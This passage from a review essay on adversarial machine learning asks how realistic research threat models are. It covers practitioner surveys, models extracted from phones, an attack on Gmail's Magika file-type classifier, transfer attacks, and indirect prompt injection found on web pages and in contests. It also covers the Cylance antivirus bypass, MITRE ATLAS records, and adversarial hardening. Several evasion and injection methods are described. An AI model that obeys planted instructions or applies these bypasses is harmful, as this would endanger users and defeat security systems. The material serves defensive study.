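The remaining 19.1% of practitioners did not answer. Grosse and colleagues point out that most papers need a moderate number of queries, while companies tend to allow either very few or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so this mismatch matters less than it seems. The last three rows add up to about 24%, which is the share of systems where an attacker could make 1,000 queries. At most 44% would allow even a handful, so reducing the number of queries an attack needs to almost nothing would less than double the number of possible targets.

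The survey supports the critics most strongly on access to a model's parameters and on the share of training data an attacker controls. Its results on queries are mixed.

### Who answered, and what they could know

Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that assumes a random sample, and their participants chose to take part. All could read English, and more than three-quarters worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe. One of the Slack groups was for people interested in machine learning security. Practitioners who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access than others, so having too many security enthusiasts in the sample may not have distorted the results much.

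A bigger problem is that each participant described one project, so a prototype at a start-up counts as much as a product with a billion users. The definition of a third party also leaves out clients, although an attacker can often become one by paying, like the phisher who subscribes to a security company's product to check its blocklist. Participants could report only the access they knew about, so Grosse and colleagues caution that the real exposure may be higher.

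### Open, closed and invisible systems

Deployed systems that accept inputs from outsiders differ widely in the access they give. Some are open, with public code, such as the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, while others are closed and show only their outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues note that some closed systems, like Google Translate, are free for anyone to use, while others charge a fee or limit queries. With an invisible system, users may never learn that it reacted.

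A product can belong to two of these categories at once. A company's network administrators may buy a closed intrusion detector and see every alarm it raises, while the detector is invisible to the employees whose traffic it inspects. An attacker on an employee's computer can send the detector as much traffic as they like but still learn almost nothing.

Facebook's defence against spam is the most detailed public example of an invisible system. It has four layers, which Apruzzese and colleagues call automation, access, activity and application.

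| Layer | What it checks | What could give a spammer away |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Is a person or a program acting? | Many attempts in a short time |
| Access | Did the account get its permissions legitimately? | A fake account or a stolen login token |
| Activity | Does the account behave like an ordinary user's? | Unusually fast posting or odd patterns of contact |
| Application | Does the content break the rules? | A pornographic picture |

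Most query-based attacks submit so many slightly different versions of an input that the attacker needs a program to send them. If the automation layer stops the program before any classifier in the application layer processes an image, the attacker learns nothing about the classifier from the queries.

An attacker who slows down still has trouble interpreting the results. If a spammer posts two versions of a picture on Facebook and only the first appears, the second may have failed because the account was new or had posted twice within a minute. In a laboratory, only the difference between the pictures could explain the result. The layers also share information, so the activity layer may allow fewer actions to an account that the access layer found suspicious but did not block. A separate component then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait, so even a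 post that stays up doesn't prove that the picture fooled the classifier.

This is why a query budget from a paper can be meaningless for such a product. But Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam gets past each layer, so we can't tell from their account how much harder the layers make an attack. The layers also don't stop an attacker from preparing pictures on another model.

### Models that anyone can download

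Companies that put a model on a customer's phone give up much of this control. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of these, the model was an unencrypted file that anyone could copy. Encryption did not help the others much, since an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Sun and colleagues ran such apps on their own device and copied the decrypted models from its memory. They obtained 18 different models, which were used in 347 apps, or 43% of the apps with protected models. Some of the models recognised faces or checked identity cards.

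*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) studies the models that Apple builds into its operating systems for jobs such as sorting text messages and ranking contacts. The researchers gathered 1,137 model files from system images and devices, and found readable parameters in 368 of them. The total includes copies of the same model from different platforms.

An attacker who has the model must still get an input to it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026) that extracting a model from one's own phone is usually more practical than controlling what another person's phone feeds to the model, though extraction can be hard if, for example, the developer uses custom encryption. If an app examines photographs that the phone's owner takes of a skin lesion, a stranger has no obvious way to alter them,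 so evasion may be unrealistic even where white-box access is realistic.

Text messages are an exception, since strangers can send them. Agyemang and colleagues changed how Apple's filter for Indian English classified 13 of 20 messages by inserting invisible characters, which required no gradients. When they wrote ten phishing messages by hand and left them unaltered, Apple's filters labelled eight or nine as transactional, the category for messages such as bank notices. They measured the filters' labels, not where the phone finally put each message. Still, a phisher could have had white-box access to these filters without needing to use it.

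### An attack on Gmail's malware scanner

A white-box attack can also be worth the effort. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind attacked Gmail's attachment scanning. Thorough scanning is slow, so Gmail first looks for signatures of known malware and then sends each file to a scanner for its type, such as one for PDFs. A neural network called Magika helps identify the type. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner that is not designed to detect malware in PDFs.

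Google had published Magika's code and parameters. The researchers suspected that Gmail ran the same version and confirmed this by sending files through Gmail and watching how it handled them. An outsider could have done the same, so it was realistic to assume that an attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Magika reads only the first 512, middle 512 and last 512 bytes of each file. The researchers used its gradients to find the most influential bytes and changed only those that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as comments. On seven common file types, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time.

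They then tested the whole product, with the Gmail team's permission. They altered a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect and emailed it to a second account of their own. Gmail delivered it. They first had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail would otherwise have sent the file to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Some computers will not open a file without this extension, although Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, did. The test shows that the attack can work on a real product but does not measure how often it would.

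To stop relying on the public parameters, the researchers trained a new version of the model from a different random starting point and kept it private, so that an attacker would have to rely on transfer from a substitute model. With 10 changed bytes, attacks prepared on one substitute succeeded 35% of the time. But attackers who trained enough substitutes, and looked for changes that fooled all of them, did almost as well as they would with the real model. The private model could also be changed to read different parts of the file, which delayed attackers but did not stop them. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered up to 15. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded.

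They chose a solution that uses a secret key. Before a file reaches the model, a program scrambles each block of 16 bytes with one round of the cipher AES. Full AES uses at least ten rounds and would leave no pattern for the model to learn, but a single round preserves enough of the pattern for the model to identify files. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it in Gmail.

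The design nearly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the attacker may know everything except the key and the trained parameters. But changing the key takes a lot of work, because Google would have to retrain the model on files scrambled with the new one. The researchers concede that an attacker who has the key and parameters, or who can make a very large number of queries, could still succeed. Nothing limits a malware author to changing 50 bytes, either, because nobody inspects the file by eye. The researchers treat the number of bytes as a rough measure of difficulty, and they aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system.

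### What transfer requires

In the Gmail experiments, attackers knew Magika's design and could collect similar files. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when attackers have to guess how a model was designed and trained. They had tried to test large companies' models through public interfaces, but did not know how to train a substitute model because they did not know what data the companies had used, how many examples of each class it contained, or which architecture (arrangement of a network's layers) the model had. On each of these three points, the attacker's choice can either match the company's or differ from it, which gives eight cases.

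To compare the cases, they trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of pictures from Bing and another from Google, created four class balances ranging from an even split to 20/80, and used three architectures. This gave 24 models per task. They used each model in turn as the substitute and tested its adversarial examples on all 24. They ran almost 13,000 tests, using seven standard attacks and six simple changes such as blurring.

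Architecture mattered most. The standard attacks worked best when the attacker's model and the target shared an architecture, and almost failed when they did not. Using pictures from another search engine weakened the attacks less. Results also varied by task, with attacks transferring poorly between the bicycle models, which were nearly perfect, and much better between the models for men and women, which made more mistakes. Simple changes to the pictures beat the standard attacks in about a quarter of the comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed. An attacker who knows nothing about the target may therefore do better by covering part of a picture with a black square than by computing gradients.

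Class imbalance could help real attackers. When one class made up 20% of the target's training data, attackers could easily get the model to mistake members of that class for the larger one, but the reverse was very hard. Malware and spam are often the smaller class, and attackers want them to pass as ordinary files and messages.

These were simple two-class image tasks, and each attack used only one substitute. In the Gmail study, attackers raised their success rate above 90% by training up to 4,096 substitutes, even when the private model read unknown parts of each file. Papers that report high transfer rates between similar models probably overstate what a casual attacker could do. But a patient attacker could do better than the near-failures in Alecci and colleagues' study suggest, at least against a model like Magika, which is small and takes little compute to train.

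### Open-weight language models and agents

Most attackers can't afford to train a large language model, but many companies now publish the parameters of theirs, which makes them open-weight models. If a product runs on an unmodified open-weight model, attackers can practise on an exact copy, so they have white-box access.

Some owners let strangers send queries too, probably without meaning to. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, covered by The Hacker News (2026), describes a 293-day search that found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Nearly half had models that could use tools, for example to run code, and a core of about 23,000 computers accounted for most of the activity. But when the internet-scanning company Censys sent two harmless questions to about 10,600 Ollama computers, only 1,500 answered either one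 (*Ollama Drama*).

Agents also change the answer, because indirect prompt injection does not require the attacker to be a user. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that planted instructions may even take effect without any input from the user. A company could truthfully tell a survey that outsiders cannot query its internal assistant, even though the assistant reads email from anyone. Google has already found planted instructions on ordinary web pages.

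Someone who plants instructions often cannot see what the agent does with them, so papers that assume otherwise may again be giving attackers too much access. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which the organisers call permissive. A stranger who posts a web page would have much less to learn from. Even with the contestants' level of access, success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least.

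Attackers who get no feedback from their target can partly make up for it by transferring attacks from other models. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models in the competition also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker could subscribe to a well-defended agent, test pages on it until one succeeds, and then use that page against agents they cannot observe. Papers can usually assume that attackers control some of an agent's input, but attackers' access to feedback depends on whether they can buy or build something similar to their target.

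### A survey that could settle the question

Researchers would do better to draw a random sample of deployed systems, from sources such as app stores and lists of security products, than to survey volunteers again. Another such survey would have the same weaknesses as the first, and interviews about what worries practitioners, like those in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), cannot show what attackers can reach. For each sampled system, researchers could ask what five kinds of people can do: an anonymous visitor, a paying customer, an employee, someone who can only send an email or publish a web page, and someone who owns a device with the model on it.

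If about 4% of systems expose everything a white-box attack needs, estimating that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would require a sample of $1.96^2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96 / 0.01^2$, or roughly 1,500 systems. Researchers should also report results weighted by the number of users, since a flaw in one large email service may matter more than flaws in a hundred prototypes.

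Auditors could then check some of the answers, with the owners' permission. They could submit slightly altered copies of a harmless file until the system blocked them, and record how many answers they got, how quickly and in how much detail. This would show whether systems with "unlimited" queries have no limit, or whether a layer like Facebook's intervenes after the first few dozen. They could also compare the system's behaviour with that of public models, as the researchers did with Magika, and check whether outsiders can add to the training data.

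Researchers would also have to ask the same questions about the attackers in published papers, because labels like "black-box" leave out most of the differences between them. If every paper stated how many queries the attacker makes, what feedback the attacker gets and where any substitute model comes from, readers could look up how many real systems allow that attack.

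## What real attackers have been caught doing

Researchers need documented exploits to learn what attackers choose to do, because a survey of access shows only what they could do to a system. Documented exploits are recorded attacks by real adversaries on deployed systems. Few are public, because usually only the attacker and the company see an attack, and neither gains much by publishing it. One company did let Apruzzese and colleagues study the logs of the commercial phishing detector described earlier.

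### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The researchers looked in the July 2022 logs only at pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers targeted most. The detector gave 9,174 of these pages an uncertain score, which sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples and stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had 100 candidates. The other 4,500 pages they reviewed had received uncertain scores for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo missing from the detector's training data.

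| Trick | Pages that used it (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some phishers combined tricks. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking interfere with software that reads text from pictures, and phishers have used such methods for decades. Other phishers left out the company's name or logo, and six pages had neither. One phisher wrote "Passwrd", presumably so that a program searching for "password" would miss it.

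None of these tricks requires a gradient, but Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how anyone made a page. A blurred logo looks much the same whether the phisher guessed that blurring would help, tried ten versions and kept the one that lasted longest, or ran an optimisation program that produced the blur. Forensic methods may one day tell these apart, but for now only the phisher could confirm which method they used.

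Even if none of the 100 pages came from gradient-based attacks, such attacks could still account for about 3% of all such pages. If their share were $p$, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ exceeds about 3%. At the rate the researchers found candidates, the full set of 9,174 pages would contain about 200 of them, and 3% of those would be six pages a month.

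Even this bound is unreliable. The formula assumes a random sample, but the researchers took the first 100 candidates they found in one month of one company's logs. They also judged screenshots by eye. A page with a change too small to see would look like any other phishing page, so they might have discarded it before it could become one of the 100.

A bigger problem is that the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attack worked perfectly, the detector would give the page a low phishing score and no analyst would see it. Pages whose tricks failed completely are missing too, so nobody can calculate from these figures how often blurring works. The study is good evidence that phishers use crude tricks against image classifiers with some success, but much weaker evidence that they use only crude tricks.

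### How the scoring shaped a contest

In the 2021 phishing contest, four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. Two of the teams published their methods, which makes it easier to see how attackers work. Contestants could see the exact score each detector gave a page, which is far more than a phisher learns. Even so, the winners used detailed knowledge of how web pages work to rewrite the pages' code, rather than relying on an automated search.

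The scoring rules help explain why. Among teams with a perfect result, the one with the fewest queries won, and everyone could see the leading score. On day 12, a contestant working alone took the lead with 608 queries, so every other team knew it had to use fewer. The eventual runners-up first submitted pages on day 31 and reached 343 queries on day 41. Seven hours later, the winners submitted nine successful pages, and they finished with 320 queries.

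The winners said they first considered using many queries to build a copy of the detectors, but changed their minds when they saw that the leader had needed only 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because the winners had already made a submission on day 31 and could hardly have started so late. They still conclude that without the public leaderboard the winners might have built the copy, which would have taken more queries but perhaps less human effort.

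The entry with the fewest queries took the most human time, at least in calendar days. Its two-person team took 42 days, or 84 person-days, seven times the solo contestant's 12. The contest suggests that attackers conserve whatever is scarce. Its rules made queries scarce, so the leading teams relied on time and expertise instead.

### Researchers' demonstrations and real crimes

To look beyond phishing, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports about AI failures as of August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This suggests that such attacks were rarely reported, but a keyword search is a poor way to count them because a journalist writing about a fraudster in a wig has no reason to use either term.

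The database also includes attacks that no criminal carried out. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), for example, describes how security researchers got past an antivirus product. Cylance's product scored every program from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless), and the researchers found these scores in its log files. They then took the encrypted model and the scoring code from an installed copy, which let them score any file.

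The model used 7,000 features, and many depended only on the text strings inside a program. The researchers also noticed that Cylance had made exceptions for a few dozen families of programs, including an online game. They guessed that the model associated the game's text with harmless programs, so they bought the game, copied its text and added it to the end of a hacking tool called Mimikatz. The tool's score rose from −852 to 999. The same method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

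The researchers had full white-box access, yet they computed no gradients and described themselves as "not AI experts". Finding the method took skill, but CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about software flaws, noted that unsophisticated attackers could use it on any program, because they only had to add text. Cylance began sending out a patch on 21 July 2019. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the home edition was still vulnerable and published the list of strings.

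MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, tries to separate such demonstrations from real attacks in *ATLAS* (2026), its public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It labels each case an "exercise" if researchers or testers carried it out, or an "incident" if a real adversary did. PromptRiskDB's copy of the Cylance record, *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, has the label "exercise".

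| Target | Attacker | Method | ATLAS label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus product, 2019 | Outside researchers | Adding text from a video game to malware | Exercise |
| Proofpoint's email filter, 2019 | Outside researchers | Practising on a copy of the model | Exercise |
| Kaspersky's malware detector, 2021 | The company's own researchers | Using gradients from a substitute model | Exercise |
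| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Users of the forum 4chan | Sending abusive messages | Incident |
| ID.me's identity checks, 2020–2021 | One fraudster | Forged licences and wigs | Incident |
| Users of the software library PyTorch, 2022 | Unknown | A malicious package with a trusted name | Incident |

The attacks on Proofpoint and Kaspersky closely resemble those in academic papers. Proofpoint's filter left its scores in the headers of delivered emails. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of the model. With the copy, they wrote malicious emails that passed the real filter. Kaspersky's researchers trained a substitute model on their company's own verdicts. They altered malware with a gradient-based method until the substitute accepted it, and most of the altered files also evaded the real model. These exercises show that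 methods from the literature can work on commercial products, but not that any criminal has used them.

The incidents required much less technique than the attacks in research papers. Microsoft's Tay was a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, so anyone who talked to it could alter its training data. Users coordinated to send it racist and offensive messages, often through a "repeat after me" command. Tay began sending similar messages to other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. This was a poisoning attack by people who had the access that poisoning papers assume, but they didn't need to calculate what to write.

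The fraud against ID.me shows how an attack can succeed while the model works correctly. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences that carried other people's details. For each claim, he sent ID.me a selfie in the matching wig. The software correctly matched the two faces but did not detect that the licence was forged. He received at least 3.4 million dollars before investigators caught him, and a court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

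MITRE (2023) reports another, much larger fraud, in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system caused losses of more than 77 million dollars. MITRE calls this an "adversarial attack", but that phrase can cover anything from a computed pattern to a stolen photograph. Whatever method the attackers used, the loss shows that defeating face recognition can be very profitable.

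### Reading the incident records

Among fifteen consecutive ATLAS records that MITRE added between 2020 and 2023, twelve are exercises and three are incidents: Tay, ID.me and PyTorch. In the PyTorch case, someone uploaded a malicious package under the same name as one PyTorch relied on, and it stole access keys and other files from people who installed it. PyTorch is software for building models, but this was an ordinary software attack on its users, and the attacker didn't need to fool, copy or poison a model.

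MITRE adds cases that people submit or publish, so these fifteen records are not a random sample. But they show why the total number of cases in ATLAS is a poor measure of crime. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, describes ATLAS as having "57 real-world case studies". A reader could easily take that to mean 57 crimes, although many of the cases are exercises.

In October 2025, MITRE began rating techniques as well as cases. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real adversary has used it in an incident. Critics of academic papers ask for a similar distinction.

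However, each rating covers a whole technique, which can include very different attacks. MITRE files both the ID.me fraud and Kaspersky's gradient-based attack under evading an AI model. The ID.me fraud, carried out by a man in a wig, is enough to make that technique "realized", even if no criminal has ever used a gradient-based attack. To find out whether a particular academic attack has been used in the real world, a reader has to check the cases behind the rating.

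Incident databases can also mix attacks on AI with attacks that only use AI. A criminal who plays a cloned voice to an employee to get money transferred is using AI to fool a person, while one who plays the same recording to a bank's voice-recognition system is also attacking AI. Only attacks on AI can show whether the threat models in adversarial machine learning are realistic. Counting every AI-assisted scam would make the attackers the field studies seem far more common than the evidence shows.

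### Planted instructions on the web

Indirect prompt injection is easier to observe than most attacks because anyone who plants instructions on a public web page leaves them where researchers can find them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 archive from the non-profit Common Crawl. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

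They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 12,075 came from the archive's 1.2 billion addresses, and the rest came from the internet-scanning services Censys and Shodan. The archived instructions appeared on 9,676 pages, or roughly 8 in every million, and on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. The true number is probably higher, because the search could miss instructions that were disguised or written in languages other than English.

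| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading an AI system | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than 15,387. Most of the people who wrote them were not criminals in the ordinary sense. About 80% of the instructions were in content written by the website's own operator, and the most common one was for an AI system to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classify such disruption as offensive, but its main targets were programs that collect web content, so many of the operators may have seen themselves as defending their sites. Only 13 of the instructions were meant to steal anything, and most of those were aimed only at the AI system's own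 hidden instructions.

The researchers then tested whether the instructions worked. They gave 100 of them, each on its original page, to 13 language models and asked for a summary. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. When the page was in plain text, small models obeyed the planted instruction in 8% of trials, and other groups of models did so in 2.4% to 3.4%. Across all formats, the commercial closed models obeyed in only 5 of 800 trials.

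Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the page's formatting. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human readers, for example because they were in the page's technical headers or in tiny type. A model given the page's code can detect that this text is hidden, but in plain text it looks like the rest of the page. The low attack success rates for full web code are partly due to the code often being too long for the model to process. In six trials, a model identified the planted instruction as an attack but still followed it.

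These rates apply to summaries, and obeying often meant something harmless, such as answering in German. They don't measure how often an agent would send someone's files to a stranger. The website owners also may not have tested their instructions, whereas contestants in the public competition described earlier could watch how the agents reacted.

### From pranks to fraud

Google searched the same archive over several months, using an automated filter, a language model to judge intent and a final check by people. It found pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking in AI answers, and requests that AI systems stay away. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

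Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive's monthly snapshots also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages. Unless Google adjusted for this, a larger snapshot in February could explain some of the rise.

In 2025, security researchers published effective methods of stealing data through planted instructions, but Google found no significant use of them. Most of the malicious pages it found seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

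Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious attempts in *Fooling AI Agents*. In December 2025 the team reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to plant instructions meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Its author had numbered and labelled the hiding methods in the code, which suggests they were working through a list. Other pages tried to promote a fake betting site or make an AI agent sign its user up for a paid subscription.

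Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such instructions had fooled a working ad-review system. It rated the severity of each attack by what the attacker wanted, because defenders seldom see which attacks succeed. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent ever read it. The ratings are useful for ranking motives, but they don't measure damage.

Documenting an exploit against an agent requires a record of the planted instruction, the agent that read it and the harmful action that followed. A web scan finds only the instruction, and the records of the agent's actions usually belong to its operator or user. Researchers who attack a product themselves can record all three, and MITRE lists several such exercises. In January 2023, one person got a mathematics assistant that ran code it had written to reveal a secret access key. A few months later, a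 researcher showed that a web page could make ChatGPT send a user's conversation to an outsider.

Web scans also miss attackers who choose their victims. Someone who wants one company's files would more likely email that company's AI assistant than publish a page and hope the assistant visits it. Common Crawl contains no private email and little social media. The scans are therefore good evidence about indiscriminate attacks on the open web but weak evidence about targeted ones.

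### Whether criminals follow researchers

If criminals adopt academic attacks after a delay, research on attacks that nobody uses yet could still be well timed. The spread of planted instructions provides some support for this. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023. Khodayari and colleagues later checked older copies of their pages and found planted instructions in about two-thirds of those from October 2024, so crude versions had spread within two years at most. Data theft has spread more slowly. The ChatGPT demonstration was in May 2023, but the October 2025 scan found only 13 attempts to steal data.

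Google offers a plausible explanation for the delay. Until recently, an attacker who took control of an AI system often could not reliably make it do anything harmful. As agents gain access to email, files and payments, controlling one becomes more valuable. On this view, the timing of criminal attacks depends more on the value of the target than on when the first paper appeared.

Some attackers found ways to evade detection without reading any papers, and researchers followed them, so evasion does not fit a simple pattern of delay between research and use. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of gradient-based attacks in the phishing pages they examined, although image researchers had been publishing such attacks for almost nine years. The phishers were using tricks older than most of that research. Spammers, too, were misspelling words to get past filters before researchers began to study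 the practice.

The delay seems to depend on how easily others can copy the attack and whether they already have an easier method. A planted instruction is a sentence that anyone can paste into a page, whereas a gradient-based phishing page requires a substitute model, and blurring a logo may work nearly as well. Six cases and two web scans are too few to estimate a typical delay. Leaving out attacks that nobody has used yet would also make the average look too short, because they may still be used later.

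### What missing reports mean

A lack of reports can also mean that nobody noticed, recognised or disclosed the attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies notice half of all attacks on their models, recognise one in ten of those as attacks rather than ordinary errors, and publish one in ten of the attacks they recognise. A thousand attacks would then produce five public reports. If companies published twice as many of the attacks they recognised, the same thousand attacks would produce ten.

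Companies have reasons not to disclose attacks, such as embarrassment and the fear of helping other attackers. MITRE has set up a way for organisations to share anonymised incidents, which suggests that they do not report all of them publicly. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents are shared only through such channels.

Some attacks are also much harder to detect than others. The abuse of Tay was public within hours, and the ID.me fraudster left a trail of payments. But someone who steals a model through its public interface, or tests whether a patient's record was in its training data, sends queries that may look like any other customer's, so even a careful company might never notice. The absence of reports is therefore weakest as evidence about model stealing and membership inference.

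Failing to find an attack is stronger evidence that it is rare when someone has looked where it would appear. Apruzzese and colleagues examined thousands of pages at a company that phishers attack every day. Google searched billions of pages for instructions that attackers had to leave in the open, and would probably have noticed if published theft methods were common on those pages. Neither result rules out rare or well-hidden attacks, but both are better evidence than a database search that returns a handful of reports.

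### Cheaper expertise

Critics say real attackers use crude methods because better ones take too many resources, but AI is making expertise easier to get. Google expects attacks on AI systems through planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because criminals are automating their work with AI agents. It has already seen planted instructions that seem to come from an automated tool for improving search rankings, which would spare some website owners from writing their own.

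Even before AI agents, the Cylance bypass required expertise only once. Skilled people had to reverse-engineer the product, but after that anyone could add the same text to any malware. An AI agent that could do the initial work would remove the need for those experts. Similarly, a team in the phishing contest that could hand 84 days of careful work to an agent would have had less reason to choose between saving queries and saving labour.

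Cheaper expertise makes the economic argument weaker as a forecast, but not as an explanation of what attackers did in 2022. It also doesn't mean that criminals will switch to the attacks in academic papers. A phisher whose blurred logos still work has no reason to compute gradients, even if an agent would do it for a few dollars. The phisher would have a reason to switch if defenders improved their detectors to recognize blurred logos and the old tricks stopped working.

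## Does protection against unrealistic attacks help against real ones?

Hardening means training a model on adversarial examples. Defenders can harden a detector against a real attack, such as blurred logos, by training it on examples of that attack. Researchers have more often used artificial attacks, such as bounded perturbations. If hardening against artificial attacks also protects a model from real ones, an unrealistic threat model does little harm.

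Artificial attacks take less time and effort to produce than realistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 45.3 seconds to produce one altered piece of malware that still worked, compared with 0.002 seconds for an artificial example. At those speeds, producing 1,500 examples takes about 19 hours if they must work and 3 seconds if they are artificial. Someone also has to design a realistic attack for each kind of product, whereas standard gradient attacks are available in software libraries.

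### Changing the numbers or changing the object

The model in a typical malware detector receives only a list of features, such as the program's size or the functions it uses. In a feature-space attack, the researcher edits this list directly, while in a problem-space attack, the researcher edits the program, which changes the list. For a digital photograph the two are nearly the same, because an attacker can set any pixel to any permitted value. For a program, there is usually no way to work backwards from an edited list to a program that has those features. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park, 2020) noted that many proposed attacks produce only an edited list.

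*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints that a problem-space attack must meet.

| Constraint | For a malicious program | For malicious network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker may be able to add code but not remove it | The attacker controls the packets they send but not the replies |
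| Preserved semantics | The program must still run and do its damage | The connection must still work and carry the attack |
| Plausibility | An analyst should see an ordinary program | The traffic should resemble ordinary use |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change must survive tools that strip out unused code | The receiving computer must not discard the packets as faulty |

Meeting these constraints often changes features the attacker did not mean to change. If $x$ is the original list of features and $\delta$ is the intended change, the altered program has features $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the side effects.

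An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Windows programs import ready-made functions for tasks such as opening a file. Suppose a detector has a feature for each of several thousand functions, set to 1 if the program imports it and 0 if not, and another for the total number of imports. It labels any program that scores above 0 as malware. Importing a function typical of harmless programs lowers the score by 0.3, but every import also adds 0.1 through the total. A piece of malware imports 40 functions, each with its own feature, and scores 1.2.

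A feature-space attack sets five harmless-looking functions to 1 and lowers the total import count from 40 to 38. The score falls by 1.7 to −0.5, so the attack succeeds. But the new list describes a program that imports 45 particular functions but only 38 in total, which is impossible. In a real program, five more imports raise the total to 45, and the score is 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the detector still catches it.

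However, a real attacker can keep adding harmless-looking imports. Each one lowers the score by 0.2 once the total is taken into account, so seven bring it to −0.2. A researcher who limits the size of the change might never consider an attack this large. Besides allowing changes that no real attacker could make, the artificial setup rules out some that a real attacker would make.

This limits how far the argument for assuming the strongest attacker applies to hardening. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack also exists within the limits set by the real constraints. A defence that stopped every such feature-space attack would therefore stop every real one. Hardening does much less, because the model learns only from the kinds and sizes of change included in its training.

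Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on the Android malware detector DREBIN and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of both detectors. Their software copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, though analysis tools cannot easily detect this. Every altered app got past both detectors, excluding apps on which the software failed. Sec-SVM did force the attack to change more features, but making an evasive app still took only minutes on average. Sec-SVM also caught fewer malicious test apps than DREBIN before the attack, 4,108 of 5,952 compared with 5,330.

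### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared hardening on artificial examples with hardening on realistic ones in three areas. In each, they trained one model normally, one on artificial examples and one on realistic examples, then tested all three against a realistic attack.

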